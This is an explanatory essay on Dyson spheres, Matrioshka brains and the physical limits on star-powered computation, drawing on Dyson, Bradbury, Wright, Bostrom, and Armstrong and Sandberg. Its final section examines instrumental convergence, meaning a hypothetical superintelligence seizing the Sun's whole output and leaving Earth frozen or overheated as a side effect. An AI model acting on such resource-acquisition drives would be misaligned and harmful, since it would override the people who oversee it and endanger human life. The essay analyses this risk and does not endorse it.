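# Dyson Spheres and Matrioshka Brains in Reasoning About Superintelligence

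## What are a Dyson sphere and a Matrioshka brain, and how much could one compute?

A Dyson sphere is a hypothetical collection of structures around a star that captures a large share of the star's light. The physicist Freeman Dyson described the idea in 1960. In practice it would be a swarm of collectors on separate orbits, not a solid ball. A Matrioshka brain is a proposed computer made of several Dyson spheres, one inside another, in which each outer sphere runs on the heat that the one inside it gives off. The futurist Robert Bradbury named it in 1999, after the Russian nesting dolls. Nobody knows of a real example of either.

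Writers on superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) often discuss Dyson spheres and Matrioshka brains because a computer's power supply limits how much it can compute, and a star is by far the largest power supply near any planet. Physicists can work out that limit without knowing how to build the machine.

### Dyson's argument

*Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation* (Dyson, 1960) starts from the observation that industry develops much faster than stars do. Any aliens we might observe have therefore probably had millions of years to expand, and have expanded until they ran short of matter or energy. How far could such an expansion go in a solar system like ours?

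Population and industry growing at 1% a year would increase a trillionfold in about 3,000 years. Dyson proposed using Jupiter as building material. Taking the planet apart would need about 10^44 ergs, the Sun's output over 800 years. Jupiter's mass, spread over a sphere at twice the Earth's distance from the Sun, would come to 200 grams per square centimetre, a layer two to three metres thick. Dyson thought people could live comfortably in this layer, and that it could also hold the machinery to exploit the sunlight falling on its inner side.

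A Dyson sphere must eventually radiate away all the energy it captures, or it would keep heating up. At twice the Earth's distance from the Sun, its outer surface would settle at 200 to 300 K and radiate in the infrared, at wavelengths around 10 microns. From outside, the star would look like a large infrared source that is dark in visible light.

The arithmetic is more secure than the assumption that a species keeps growing until it fills the space available. That idea comes from Malthus, and Dyson offered it as a reasonable expectation, but he said explicitly that he was not predicting it for humans.

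The word "sphere" has misled people ever since. Dyson had written "artificial biosphere", meaning an inhabited region of any shape. Bradbury (1999), in *HISTORY*, a mailing-list post on the idea's past, blamed a news report that came out within weeks and called the structure a "ball". Readers wrote to *Science* in response. According to a review by the astronomer Jason Wright, Wright (2020), Dyson replied that a solid shell or ring was "mechanically impossible" and that he had meant a "loose collection or swarm of objects". One problem with a rigid shell is that the star's gravitational pulls on its different parts cancel exactly, wherever the star sits inside it, so nothing keeps the two centred and a small nudge can send the shell drifting into the star.

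Later work qualifies this slightly. *Ringworlds And Dyson Spheres Can Be Stable* (Cowing, 2025) reports a calculation in which a rigid shell is stable if it sits in a system of two massive bodies orbiting each other. *Stability of interstellar big dumb objects* (2026), on the interstellar flight website Centauri Dreams, describes a looser design by the engineer Colin McInnes, a "Dyson bubble" consisting of a constellation of discs that would keep its arrangement without constant steering.

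In a 2008 interview with Slate, quoted in Centauri Dreams' *The Dyson Sphere Search* (2022), Dyson called the Dyson sphere "a little joke" and credited the concept to Olaf Stapledon's 1937 novel *Star Maker*. But he had worked on the idea seriously. In 1966 he published a longer paper on the engineering, which included a way to take a planet apart by spinning it until the equator flies off. In a 1998 interview, Web of Stories' *The Dyson sphere*, he said that he did not altogether approve of the name but that "the idea was a good one".

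The Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, apparently the first to write "Dyson sphere" in the scientific literature, gave the field its usual yardstick in 1964. The Kardashev scale ranks civilisations by the power they use: a planet's for Type I, a star's for Type II, a galaxy's for Type III. Carl Sagan later filled in the gaps with a formula,

K = (log10 P − 6) / 10,

where P is power in watts. Each whole step is a factor of 10^10, and Type 1 falls at 10^16 watts. The Sun's 3.8 × 10^26 watts gives K = 2.06. Humanity, which used about 1.8 × 10^13 watts in 2013, comes out at 0.73.

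### Computronium and the Matrioshka brain

Dyson had habitats in mind. Using a star to power a computer required another idea, that ordinary matter in bulk could be made to compute. The physicist Norman Margolus and the computer scientist Tommaso Toffoli coined the term "programmable matter" in 1991, according to Chen, writing for the American Physical Society. They used it for CAM-8, their machine for running cellular automata, which are grids of cells where each cell changes by a simple rule that depends on its neighbours. Toffoli (2021) calls the design "indefinitely scalable". If all the cells are alike and exchange signals only with their neighbours, a builder can in principle keep adding cells until the matter runs out.

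The word "computronium" appeared that same year in the headline of Ivan Amato's news article in *Science*, *Speculating in Precious Computronium*. By 1998 it was in use on a mailing list of transhumanists, people who hope to go beyond human biology through technology. Asked there whether he had coined it, Leitl (1998) pointed to an essay by Margolus, who expected the most powerful computers of the distant future to be crystal-like arrays of identical elements. Bradbury's *Computronium* (2002) credits the nanotechnology writer Robert Freitas with inventing the word in May 1999, but it had appeared in Amato's headline eight years earlier. By 1999 it meant any matter arranged to compute as efficiently as physics allows, and the list's members imagined a whole planet of it, which they called a Jupiter brain.

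Bradbury (1999), in *M-Brains trump J-Brains*, called the Jupiter brain obsolete because an object the size of Jupiter would melt if it took in a star's full power. If it were nearly solid, it would also spend most of its energy pumping coolant. He proposed spreading the computer across shells around the star instead. The innermost shell would be made of a computronium that works at very high temperatures, and each shell further out would use a material suited to a lower temperature. In a later post, *Reversible computing & MBrains*, Bradbury (1999) listed titanium carbide, alumina, diamond, silicon and high-temperature superconductors among the candidates. Each shell would radiate its heat only outward, and that heat would power the next shell. The outermost would be barely warmer than the cosmic microwave background, the 2.7 K glow left over from the Big Bang.

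Bradbury wrote that a single layer of computronium might use about 30% of the star's energy, and that nesting layers could raise this to 80–90%. He claimed the whole machine would have 10^15 to 10^16 times the thought capacity of the human population.

The second figure, Bradbury's multiple, is about what computers using the Sun's entire output would reach if they did as much thinking per watt as human brains do. A brain runs on roughly 20 watts, so the brains of the six billion people alive in 1999 used about 1.2 × 10^11 watts in total. The Sun's output is about 3 × 10^15 times that.

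A larger computer takes longer to pass messages between its parts, because no signal can travel faster than light. A message takes more than 16 minutes to cross a sphere as wide as the Earth's orbit, which is a very long time for a processor that takes billions of steps a second. Bradbury (1999), in *Re: Matrioshka Brain detail*, agreed with a questioner that growing larger brings diminishing returns. He allowed that a compact machine with less total power could do better on a task whose parts must constantly exchange results. He also warned that his paper on the design was "more a collection of notes" than a formal presentation, so it is fair to treat his numbers as rough.

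### What limits a computer

Two physical laws cap the speed of any computer. One concerns the energy the computer contains, and the other concerns the heat it has to get rid of.

Margolus and Levitin proved the law about contained energy in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* (1998). A system with average energy E above its lowest possible level needs at least a time h/(4E), where h is Planck's constant, to pass from one state to another that is fully distinguishable from it. Over a long sequence of distinct states, the rate cannot exceed 2E/h. Each extra joule a computer contains, even if it never dissipates that energy, therefore adds at most about 3 × 10^33 operations a second.

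In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), the physicist Seth Lloyd used the theorem to calculate the maximum speed of a one-kilogram laptop. If all of its energy by E = mc² were available for logic, it could perform 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second on about 10^31 bits. Its contents would be a plasma at more than half a billion degrees, which Lloyd likened to a thermonuclear explosion. For a kilogram of ordinary matter with one bit on each atomic nucleus, he put the rate at about 10^40 operations a second. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* lowers the limit for the plasma by three to nine orders of magnitude, but its lowest figure for ordinary matter is still 10^39.

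In 1961, Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, proposed the law that erasing a bit must release a minimum amount of heat. Erasing a bit means setting it to 0 whether it was 0 or 1 before, so two different starting states lead to the same result. At the level of particles, different states never evolve into the same state, so the difference between the two starting states must be preserved somewhere. It ends up in the random motion of molecules, which is heat. The minimum heat per bit is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At 300 K, that is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. The minimum is proportionally lower for a colder machine.

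Heat is the limiting factor for a computer that runs on a star. Lloyd's laptop, a theoretical computer with a mass of one kilogram, is an extreme example. Even if it made fewer than one error in 10^10 operations, clearing those errors would take 4.04 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the Sun produces.

### What the Sun could power

Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, worked out how many bits a Dyson sphere could erase per second. A sphere in a steady state radiates exactly as much energy as it absorbs, namely the star's luminosity L. What changes on the way through is the entropy. Sunlight leaves the Sun's surface at a temperature Tₛ of about 5,800 K and carries little entropy for its energy, while infrared light leaves the sphere at a much lower temperature T and carries far more. For thermal radiation the entropy is 4/3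 of the energy divided by the temperature, so entropy comes in at a rate of (4/3)L/Tₛ and goes out at (4/3)L/T. The gap between the two is room for the entropy that computing creates, and each erased bit takes up k ln 2 of it. Dividing gives the rate of erasures:

r = (4/3) × (L / kT ln 2) × (1 − T/Tₛ)

The last bracket is the Carnot efficiency, the largest fraction of heat that any engine can turn into work. The factor of 4/3 arises because radiation carries away part of the heat at an effective temperature below that of the surface, so it does not breach Landauer's limit, though it appears to.

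For the Sun and a sphere at 300 K, r is about 1.7 × 10^47 erasures a second, near the 10^47 operations a second that the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives for a star-powered computer. Lloyd's figure for a kilogram of ordinary matter is 10^40 operations a second. If every operation erased a bit, about 17,000 tonnes of such matter, roughly 10^-20 of Jupiter's mass, would use the Sun's entire power output.

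So a builder would put the mass into surface area to catch sunlight and radiate heat, since the processors would not need a planet's mass. But computation grows much more slowly than the area needed to support it. Cooling the sphere from 300 K to 30 K cuts the energy needed for each erasure to a tenth and raises r to about 1.8 × 10^48, a gain of roughly ten. The heat a surface radiates is proportional to the fourth power of its temperature, so shedding the same sunlight at 30 K requires 10,000 times the area and 100 times the radius. The radius would grow from 1.7 to about 170 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, and a message would take two days to cross the sphere instead of half an hour.

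Material would also run short. Wright estimates that a shell one centimetre thick at the Earth's distance from the Sun would use roughly an Earth's mass. At the same thickness, the 30 K sphere would need about 30,000 Earths, but the Sun's planets total only about 450, so its radiators would have to be thinner than a fifth of a millimetre. Wright finds that doubling the mass of a complete sphere generally adds only about 20% to its computing. He concludes that real Dyson spheres, if there are any, would probably be small and warm. A builder with too little material to surround the star would do best to put it as close to the star as the machinery could withstand, because the extra light there outweighs the loss in efficiency.

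A swarm is somewhat less efficient than a shell because its members shade one another. In Wright's best arrangements, the total collecting area is a few times that of the sphere they orbit on, and some starlight still escapes. Both structures are very far beyond present engineering. The solar panels now in Earth orbit cover about a tenth of a square kilometre and intercept roughly 10^-19 of the Sun's light.

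The figure of 10^47 is not a safe upper limit on thought, because the formula counts only erasures, and a computer can do many operations between erasures. Some operations, such as flipping a bit, lose no information, because the input can always be recovered from the output. In 1973 Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed that any computation can be done using only such reversible steps. Physics Today (1991) credits him with the first correct and complete account of reversible computation as a physical process. A machine that took a million reversible steps for each bit it erased could do 1.7 × 10^53 operations a second with the same sunlight.

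The limits of reversible computing are less clear. In December 1999, the computer engineer Wei Dai told Bradbury that he thought the Matrioshka brain was thermodynamically wasteful, since it collects energy, computes and erases in the same place. He suggested instead a single supercooled core that never erases anything and sends its unwanted bits to the outskirts, or to a black hole, for disposal. Bradbury liked the black hole idea but doubted the core, because very cold machines need enormous radiators, and packing the processors together reintroduces the need to pump coolant. Reversible logic also needs more circuits, and more time to undo each calculation.

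Errors set a firmer limit. Lloyd notes that even a reversible computer must erase its faulty bits, which dissipates kT ln 2 of energy per bit, and Wright makes the same point about Dyson spheres. Reversibility therefore gains more when the error rate is lower, but no one knows how low that rate could be in a machine built around a star.

### Does nesting help?

Bradbury's central claim was that several layers would beat one. For computers at Landauer's limit, Wright shows that they would not, and the proof takes a few lines. Put an inner shell at temperature T₁ and an outer shell at a lower temperature T₂. The inner shell receives starlight at Tₛ, the outer one receives the inner shell's heat at T₁, and the same power L passes through both. Write C for (4/3)L / (k ln 2). The formula above then gives

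inner shell: r₁ = C × (1/T₁ − 1/Tₛ)

outer shell: r₂ = C × (1/T₂ − 1/T₁)

When the two shells' rates are added, the 1/T₁ terms cancel, leaving C × (1/T₂ − 1/Tₛ), which is the rate the outer shell would achieve without the inner one. With the inner shell at 1,000 K and the outer at 300 K, the inner one contributes 4.4 × 10^46 erasures a second and the outer one 1.24 × 10^47. The total is 1.7 × 10^47, the same as for a single 300 K shell, because the inner shell only takes over some of the work, and each erasure there takes more energy.

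Wright's proof assumes ideal engines and optical circulators, which pass light in only one direction, so that no shell warms the one inside it. When Wright repeats the calculation for less efficient engines, the inner shells lower the total. A single layer also wastes less than Bradbury supposed. A single sphere at 300 K can convert about 95% of the starlight's energy into work in the ideal case, and about 78% under a standard formula for engines running at maximum power. Bradbury gave no derivation for his figure of 30%.

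He has a better case if the computers are crude, meaning that each operation takes a fixed amount of energy, far above kT ln 2, whatever the temperature. Today's chips are roughly like this. Cooling such computers doesn't reduce the energy each operation takes, so the builder wants as much usable energy as possible. The same energy can be used more than once, because a shell turns most of the incoming power into work, the work decays into heat, and the next shell out runs an engine on that heat. This conserves energy, since the power leaving the outermost shell is still L.

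Wright gives an example with five shells, at 1,000, 300, 100, 30 and 10 K. Together they do 3.56 L of internal work, compared with a little under 1 L for any single shell. An infinite number of shells over the same temperature range would reach only 5.4 L. The three warmest shells supply 2.2 L and would fit inside the orbit of Uranus, while the 10 K shell would be about 1,500 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is. So a Matrioshka brain makes sense for a civilisation that can build several shells around its star but has not learned to build efficient computers, and even then the five shells do less than four times the work of one.

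## How much could be done with every star within reach, and how soon could it begin?

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gives the best-known estimate of how much a civilisation could compute with every star it could reach. Writers on the subject call those resources the cosmic endowment, meaning all the matter and energy a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach and use. Bostrom estimated that they could support 10^85 computer operations or more, enough to run 10^58 simulated human lives. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, gives only these two totals. The steps behind them are simple but rest on very different kinds of evidence.

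### From one star to 10^58 lives

10^47 operations a second per star × 10^20 stars × 10^18 seconds = 10^85 operations

10^85 operations ÷ 10^27 operations per life = 10^58 lives

Bostrom's figure of 10^47 operations a second is for a Dyson sphere around a star like the Sun, which would collect about 10^26 watts. The power and the Landauer limit come from physics, but the figure also assumes that engineers can build computers that run close to that limit. It is close to what Wright's formula gives at 300 K, and a colder machine could do more. *The theoretical computational limit of the solar system*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives 1.47 × 10^49 bits a second for a computer as cold as the cosmic microwave background.

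The number of stars within reach depends on how fast probes can travel. The expansion of the universe is accelerating, so distant galaxies are moving permanently out of reach. Bostrom gives 6 × 10^18 stars for probes at half the speed of light and 2 × 10^20 for probes at 99% of it. Arbital's *Cosmic endowment* gives 4 × 10^20. The limit on reach follows from standard cosmology, but the probe speeds are another engineering assumption. Bostrom also has to assume that no other civilisation gets to the stars first.

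Bostrom's figure for how long a typical star shines is 10^18 seconds, or about 32 billion years. The Sun will last only about a third as long, but it emits nearly four times his round figure of 10^26 watts, so the total energy per star is about the same.

Someone would have to maintain the collectors for all that time. *Ground to Dust* (2025) calculates that a swarm on fully randomised orbits would destroy itself in collisions within about a year. A much sparser swarm would last longer, but not nearly as long as its star. If every Sun-like star had such a swarm at some point in its life, at the Earth's distance from the Sun and with no upkeep, only about one in 20,000 would still have it.

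To convert operations into lives, Bostrom supposes that emulating a human brain takes 10^18 operations a second. A century has about 3 × 10^9 seconds, so a hundred-year life takes roughly 10^27 operations. The 10^18 figure is a guess about neuroscience. Arbital's rough figure is 10^16, which would give a hundred times as many lives.

The rest are value judgements: that an emulated life counts as much as a biological one, that these lives would be good, and that the world is better for having more of them. Bostrom also gives totals for people who doubt that emulated lives count as much. If one star in ten had a planet that supported a billion people for a billion years, the total would be about 10^35 lives. With rotating space habitats instead of planets, it might be 10^43. So counting digital minds multiplies the total by at least 10^15.

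Human lives may also be the wrong thing to count. In later work, Bostrom and Carl Shulman described digital minds that, unlike people, could be easy to copy, able to live indefinitely, and perhaps capable of far more pleasure or pain. Some digital societies might not contain separate individuals. If a thousand copies of a mind run for an hour and then merge, it is unclear how many lives that is. The 10^58 figure is better read as an amount of computing, measured in human brains running for a century. The 10^85 figure avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on what the computers are running.

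Eleven years earlier, in *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) had used a similar calculation to estimate how many potential lives are lost by delaying settlement of the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours. He assumed 10^13 stars, 10^42 operations a second for each star, and 10^17 operations a second for each brain, which would support 10^38 people at a time. About 10^38 potential lives would therefore be lost for every century of delay, or about 10^29 for every second.

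The 10^42 estimate comes from Robert Bradbury's manuscript on Matrioshka brains, and Arbital uses it too. It is 100,000 times lower than the 10^47 in *Superintelligence* because it assumes less efficient computers, though the stars are no dimmer. Each operation uses over 100,000 times the Landauer minimum at room temperature.

Despite these numbers, Bostrom concluded that a utilitarian should care far more about safety than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, and nobody today could plausibly change the date of settlement by more than decades, whereas a catastrophe that prevented settlement would lose everything. If the resources last a billion years, cutting the risk of such a catastrophe by one percentage point is worth a delay of 10 million years. The argument doesn't depend on digital minds, since even 10^10 biological people per star would mean over 10^13 potential lives lost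 per second of delay. It does depend on the premise that creating extra people is good. Someone who cares only about people who exist now, or who will exist anyway, also has a reason to want speed, because those alive today could die before the benefits arrive.

### Taking Mercury apart

In *Eternity in six hours* (2013), Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, worked out how quickly a civilisation could start using every star within reach. They wanted to sharpen the Fermi question of why we see no aliens. They used exploratory engineering, the study of designs that known physics permits but no one can yet build.

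Armstrong and Sandberg make two assumptions about future technology. The first is that people will eventually be able to do anything that nature does. Since bacteria copy themselves and brains think, self-replicating machines and AI must be possible. The second is that people can automate any task they can perform, including building more factories, so size alone would not prevent a project. They expect these technologies at some point in the next few millennia, and their timetable starts only once the technologies exist.

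The plan begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. A third of the sunlight becomes usable power, and a tenth of that power goes into launching rock off the planet, which takes about 9 megajoules a kilogram. Half of the material is suitable for collectors, which take five years to make and move into orbit around the Sun. The collectors then beam power back to Mercury, which speeds up the mining.

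On these figures, the first square kilometre of collectors lifts about 34 kilograms a second. In five years that provides enough material for nearly 700 square kilometres of collectors, at the planned 3.9 kilograms per square metre. A complete sphere at Mercury's distance from the Sun would cover about 4 × 10^16 square kilometres, so multiplying the area by 700 six times would be enough. In Armstrong and Sandberg's own calculation, dismantling Mercury takes 31 years and 85 days, with most of the mass leaving in the last four years. They don't state a doubling time, but growing from one square kilometre to the full sphere takes 55 doublings, or one about every 6.8 months on average.

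When growth is this fast, many details hardly matter. If each square kilometre produced only a tenth as much, the whole job would take roughly 50% longer. The processing time matters more, since increasing it from five years to fifty would make the job take about seven times as long.

### Six hours of sunlight

The finished swarm would power launchers that fire probes at other galaxies. Each probe carries a replicator, a machine that lands on an asteroid or planet and uses local material to build copies of itself, and then whatever else its makers want. Armstrong and Sandberg assume a replicator of 30 grams. The designs they consider range from a 500-tonne replicator, published by Robert Freitas in 1980, to a theoretical molecular assembler much lighter than a bacterium. They defend 30 grams by pointing to the acorn, which can weigh as little as a gram and is in effect a solar-powered machine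 for building an oak. If data were stored as densely as in DNA, the replicator's AI and blueprints would add no more than a few grams.

Almost all of the probe's mass is fuel for slowing down at the other end, because the launcher supplies the initial speed. The relativistic rocket equation gives the amount:

v = c × tanh(u × ln(m₀/m₁))

Here v is the speed the rocket must lose, c is the speed of light, u is the effective exhaust speed as a fraction of c, m₀ is the launch mass and m₁ is the mass that arrives. For a fusion rocket u is about 0.084, so stopping from 80% of c takes a launch mass about 450,000 times the mass that arrives, or nearly 14 tonnes for a 30-gram replicator.

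| Rocket used for stopping | Mass at launch | Speed (share of light speed) | Galaxies within reach | Probes per galaxy | Time to collect the launch energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 35 tonnes | 50% | 116 million | 2 | 30 minutes |
| Fusion | 15 tonnes | 80% | 762 million | 2 | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 5 kilograms | 99% | 4.1 billion | 40 | 2.3 hours |

The six hours in the title is the time a swarm working at one-third efficiency would take to collect the energy to launch the fusion probes, if half of it went into the probes' motion. Fusion probes need the most energy of the designs considered. The six hours doesn't include building the probes or the launchers. At about 50 billion stars per galaxy, the numbers of galaxies reachable at 50% and 99% of light speed match Bostrom's two star counts.

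With the 500-tonne replicator, the launches would take between about 900 and 11,400 years of the swarm's output, depending on the rocket, which is still very little on a cosmic scale. The paper identifies intergalactic dust and rocket efficiency as the weakest parts of the design. At 99% of light speed, a probe would be destroyed if it hit a grain of a few billionths of a gram, and the number of probes needed per target rises exponentially with the density of such grains. If there were ten times as many grains as the paper assumes, the most distant galaxies would need nearly 10^15 probes each instead of about 30.

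### Would Mercury melt first?

Armstrong and Sandberg acknowledge that showing a design is compatible with physics is much easier than working out when, how or whether anyone could build it. In Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), JS Denain and Anson Ho argue that people have studied how hard it would be to build any particular thing, such as a Dyson sphere, much less carefully than how capable AIs might become.

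Denain and Ho give two examples of successful exploratory engineering. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky showed that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket reached space. Arthur C. Clarke described communications satellites about 19 years early. Denain and Ho admit that they picked examples that worked, and that the record might look much worse with the failures included. Even the successes showed only that a technology was possible, not when it would arrive. Denain and Ho propose doing such studies under explicit assumptions about AI, such as how many AI workers there are and what machinery they control, and then varying those assumptions.

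A study of this kind can miss a major problem, as the Mercury plan shows. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, an online essay, points out that Armstrong and Sandberg left out waste heat. Near the end of the job, the swarm would send a large share of the Sun's power to one small planet. If all of the Sun's output turned into heat there, Mercury's surface would have to reach about 97,000 K to radiate it away.

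That is far hotter than the Sun's surface, and no arrangement of mirrors or lenses can use sunlight to heat something beyond the temperature of that surface. But the collectors would first turn sunlight into electricity or microwaves, shedding waste heat into space as they did so, and heating with electricity has no such limit.

The melting point of the equipment sets the practical limit on how fast Mercury can be taken apart. Mercury's iron and silicates melt at around 2,000 K and boil by about 3,000 K, and the most heat-resistant material known melts at around 4,000 K. At 3,000 K, Mercury can radiate about 3.4 × 10^20 watts. Taking the whole planet apart against its own gravity needs 1.8 × 10^30 joules. If half the power does the lifting and half becomes heat, the job takes about 170 years at 3,000 K and about 850 years at 2,000 K. If only a tenth of the power does the lifting, as Armstrong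 and Sandberg assume, it takes up to 1,500 years at 3,000 K. The project could grow exponentially for roughly its first two decades, but after that its speed would depend on how fast Mercury could cool.

Storing the heat inside the planet would not help for long. At full solar power, even if the heat spread evenly, all of Mercury would warm by more than 1 K a second and melt within hours.

A better reply is that the swarm may need only a small part of Mercury. The original plan spreads half the planet into a layer equivalent to half a millimetre of iron, but Armstrong and Sandberg thought most of the area would be film about a thousandth of a millimetre thick, held up by struts. Ignoring the struts, film that thin would need only a thousandth of Mercury's mass. Lifting the outermost thousandth takes about 0.17% of the energy needed to lift the whole planet, so at 3,000 K the time falls from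 170 years to about three months. At 1,000 K it would be about 23 years. Sandberg has since said he prefers very light foil collectors, held in place by the pressure of sunlight, and would build them from large asteroids rather than Mercury.

Collectors that thin may not work. *Did WISE detect Dyson Spheres/Structures around Gaia-2MASS-selected stars?* (2024) gives a few millimetres as the likely minimum thickness for collectors that can gather and carry the power, and 10 micrometres as the absolute minimum for an absorber. Covering the whole sphere with two millimetres of iron would take twice the mass of Mercury, so even the original plan would fail. At 10 micrometres, the swarm needs 1% of Mercury's mass, and the lifting takes about three years at 3,000 K. However, these limits apply to surfaces that absorb sunlight, and most of Armstrong and Sandberg's area is mirror, which only has to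 reflect light onto a much smaller set of engines.

Asteroids are already spread out, so each can cool separately, and their weak gravity makes material easy to lift. But the whole asteroid belt weighs 2.4 × 10^21 kilograms, less than 1% of Mercury. Spread over a sphere at Mercury's distance from the Sun, it would make a layer of iron about 7 micrometres thick. That is plenty for a sphere of the thinnest foil, but not for one of 10-micrometre absorbers. Sunlight in the belt is also roughly fifty times weaker than at Mercury, so mining there would start slowly. The claim that a mature industry could build a swarm within decades may still be right, but only if most of the swarm can be foil.

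### Would it be better to wait?

In *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2016), Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković argued that a civilisation that has claimed its galaxies should then do almost nothing for a very long time. They call this aestivation, after the way some animals sleep through a hot season. Waiting helps because the Landauer limit falls with temperature and the universe is cooling. In about 1.4 trillion years the cosmic background, now at 2.7 K, will reach a floor of roughly 3 × 10^-30 K, set by faint radiation that an accelerating universe never loses. A joule saved until then could allow about 10^30 times as many bit erasures. The Earth's mass, converted to energy then, would power more computation than converting the whole observable universe would now.

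The practical gain is smaller. Below about 10^-8 K, which the background will reach in some 270 billion years, quantum effects cause more errors than heat does, so further cooling stops reducing errors. A civilisation working at that temperature could still perform about 10^93 erasures using the ordinary matter in a single supercluster. Bostrom's 10^85 covers every reachable star, but he counted only starlight, which carries off less than 0.1% of a star's mass. Sandberg and colleagues assume that all the matter can become energy.

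Waiting requires discipline, because one impatient faction could use the saved resources early. The sleepers would also have to leave machines on guard against newcomers. Sandberg and colleagues proposed this kind of waiting as a possible answer to the Fermi question, since a sleeping civilisation would be hard to see.

Bennett, a pioneer of reversible computing, replied with Hanson and Riedel in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (2019) that the thermodynamics is wrong. The original argument assumes that the entropy from erasing bits must go into the cosmic background, but it could go into anything that is not yet in equilibrium, and today's universe is full of such things.

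Take two bodies at different temperatures. An engine running between them can power a machine that erases bits and pushes the entropy into the colder body. This can go on until the two temperatures are equal, and the number of bits erased along the way is at most

N = (S_max − S) / (k ln 2)

where S is the entropy of the two bodies at the start and S_max is their entropy once they have evened out. The temperature of the background sky does not appear in the formula, so there is nothing to gain by waiting for it to fall.

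A civilisation gains from waiting only after it has brought all the matter it can reach into equilibrium. Its one remaining resource is then the temperature difference between that matter and the sky, and the number of erasures it can perform grows roughly in inverse proportion to the sky's temperature, as Sandberg and colleagues said. Even then, Bennett and colleagues add, a civilisation with any spare matter could build an insulated box around some of the background radiation and put entropy there. The cooling sky is therefore a reason to take control of more matter, even if it is otherwise useless. Bennett and colleagues warn that their model leaves out features of a real expanding universe that could undermine both arguments.

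In their rebuttal, Bennett and colleagues accept that a civilisation loses future computing if it lets entropy escape into the sky while the sky is still warm. An ordinary Dyson sphere does this with all its waste heat, so the rebuttal does not make it the best use of a star. A civilisation that wanted the most computation in the very long run could start at once, but it would have to keep its waste entropy in matter or radiation it controlled.

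## Why might an AI seek the Sun's whole output, and who makes it a human goal?

An AI with no interest in stars could still have a reason to capture all of the Sun's light, because energy helps with almost any goal. In *The basic AI drives*, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) called such reasons "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". He argued that a system that can improve itself will come to represent its goals as a utility function, which scores every possible outcome, and will then act to raise the score. *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (Omohundro, 2007) had already listed four such drives: efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity.

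*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) introduced the usual name, instrumental convergence, for the idea that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means. Bostrom argued that a superintelligence could have reason to acquire more than the hardware needed to run its own mind, even without the concern for status that largely drives people to accumulate wealth. Mature technology could turn spare matter and energy to almost any purpose. An AI could use them to think faster or for longer, create other minds, or build backups and defences. Even an AI that cared about only one planet could use the rest of the cosmos to guard it and to work out how best to run it.

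He also expected expansion to take little effort. Once someone has built one working self-copying probe, its copies carry out the rest of the expansion, so another star system is worth taking even if its resources add only a little. An impatient agent may still expand, because it discounts future gains and the future resources needed to get them by the same factor. A Dyson sphere would also quickly collect more energy than its construction used. On Armstrong and Sandberg's figures for Mercury, the collecting area more than triples every year, so building makes sense even for an agent that values next year's energy at a third of this year's.

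Bostrom's paper does not mention Dyson spheres. Adding one to his argument shows how much power an AI could seek, since the Sun emits about 20 trillion times as much as humanity uses. It also shows how people could die as a side effect, because an AI that captured all the sunlight would leave none for crops. An AI could get more from the Sun than the light it emits, though. Jessica Taylor's *On Eating the Sun* (2025) treats the Sun's mass as the real resource. Sunlight carries away so little of that mass that an AI able to take the Sun apart might prefer not to let it burn.

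The argument applies only to an AI whose values allow it to take what it can and whose rivals cannot stop it. Bostrom's main case is a "singleton", an agent with no serious opposition. An AI that starts expanding late might find that others already control the stars. Bostrom admits that an AI unsure whether it has powerful rivals faces strategic questions that nobody yet understands well.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence?*, doubts the thesis even for an AI without rivals. He uses decision theory to work out which choices an AI with randomly chosen desires would favour, and concludes that we should not think it more likely than not to choose to acquire resources. Critics reply that acquiring resources is useful because it improves an agent's position for later choices, and that his models contain no action like this. Their point seems right about a star, which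 would give nearly any agent able to use it more options later.

### Would an AI leave a gap for the Earth?

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), Eliezer Yudkowsky disputed the reassuring argument that the solar system is so large that a superintelligence would have no use for the Earth. He attributed this argument to supporters of effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that wants technology, and AI above all, to advance as fast as possible.

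The Earth intercepts about 4.5 × 10^-10 of the Sun's light, so an AI that left a gap in its Dyson sphere to let this light through would lose that fraction of the Sun's output. Yudkowsky compares this to the wealth of the luxury-goods billionaire Bernard Arnault, who then owned $170 billion. The same fraction of his wealth is $77.18, but being that rich is no reason to expect him to send $77 to a particular stranger. In the same way, Yudkowsky argues, an AI would leave the gap only if it cared about something on Earth that needed sunlight.

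Even the tiny fraction of the Sun's light that falls on the Earth could power about 8 × 10^37 bit erasures a second at 300 K. If each operation erased one bit, that would be enough, by Bostrom's figures, to run nearly 10^20 emulated human minds.

If a sphere without a gap lay inside the Earth's orbit, its waste heat would bring the Earth about as much energy as sunlight does now, but as infrared. The Earth's average temperature would be roughly 5 °C, compared with 15 °C today. Plants cannot photosynthesise with that infrared, so most food chains would collapse. If the AI beamed much of the power out of the solar system, for instance to launch probes, the Earth would get even colder.

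An AI could make the Earth uninhabitable long before it finished a sphere. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, calculate that producing about 22,000 times present energy use from sources such as fusion would heat the planet to 100 °C. That much power is only a billionth of the Sun's output, and people would die at much lower levels.

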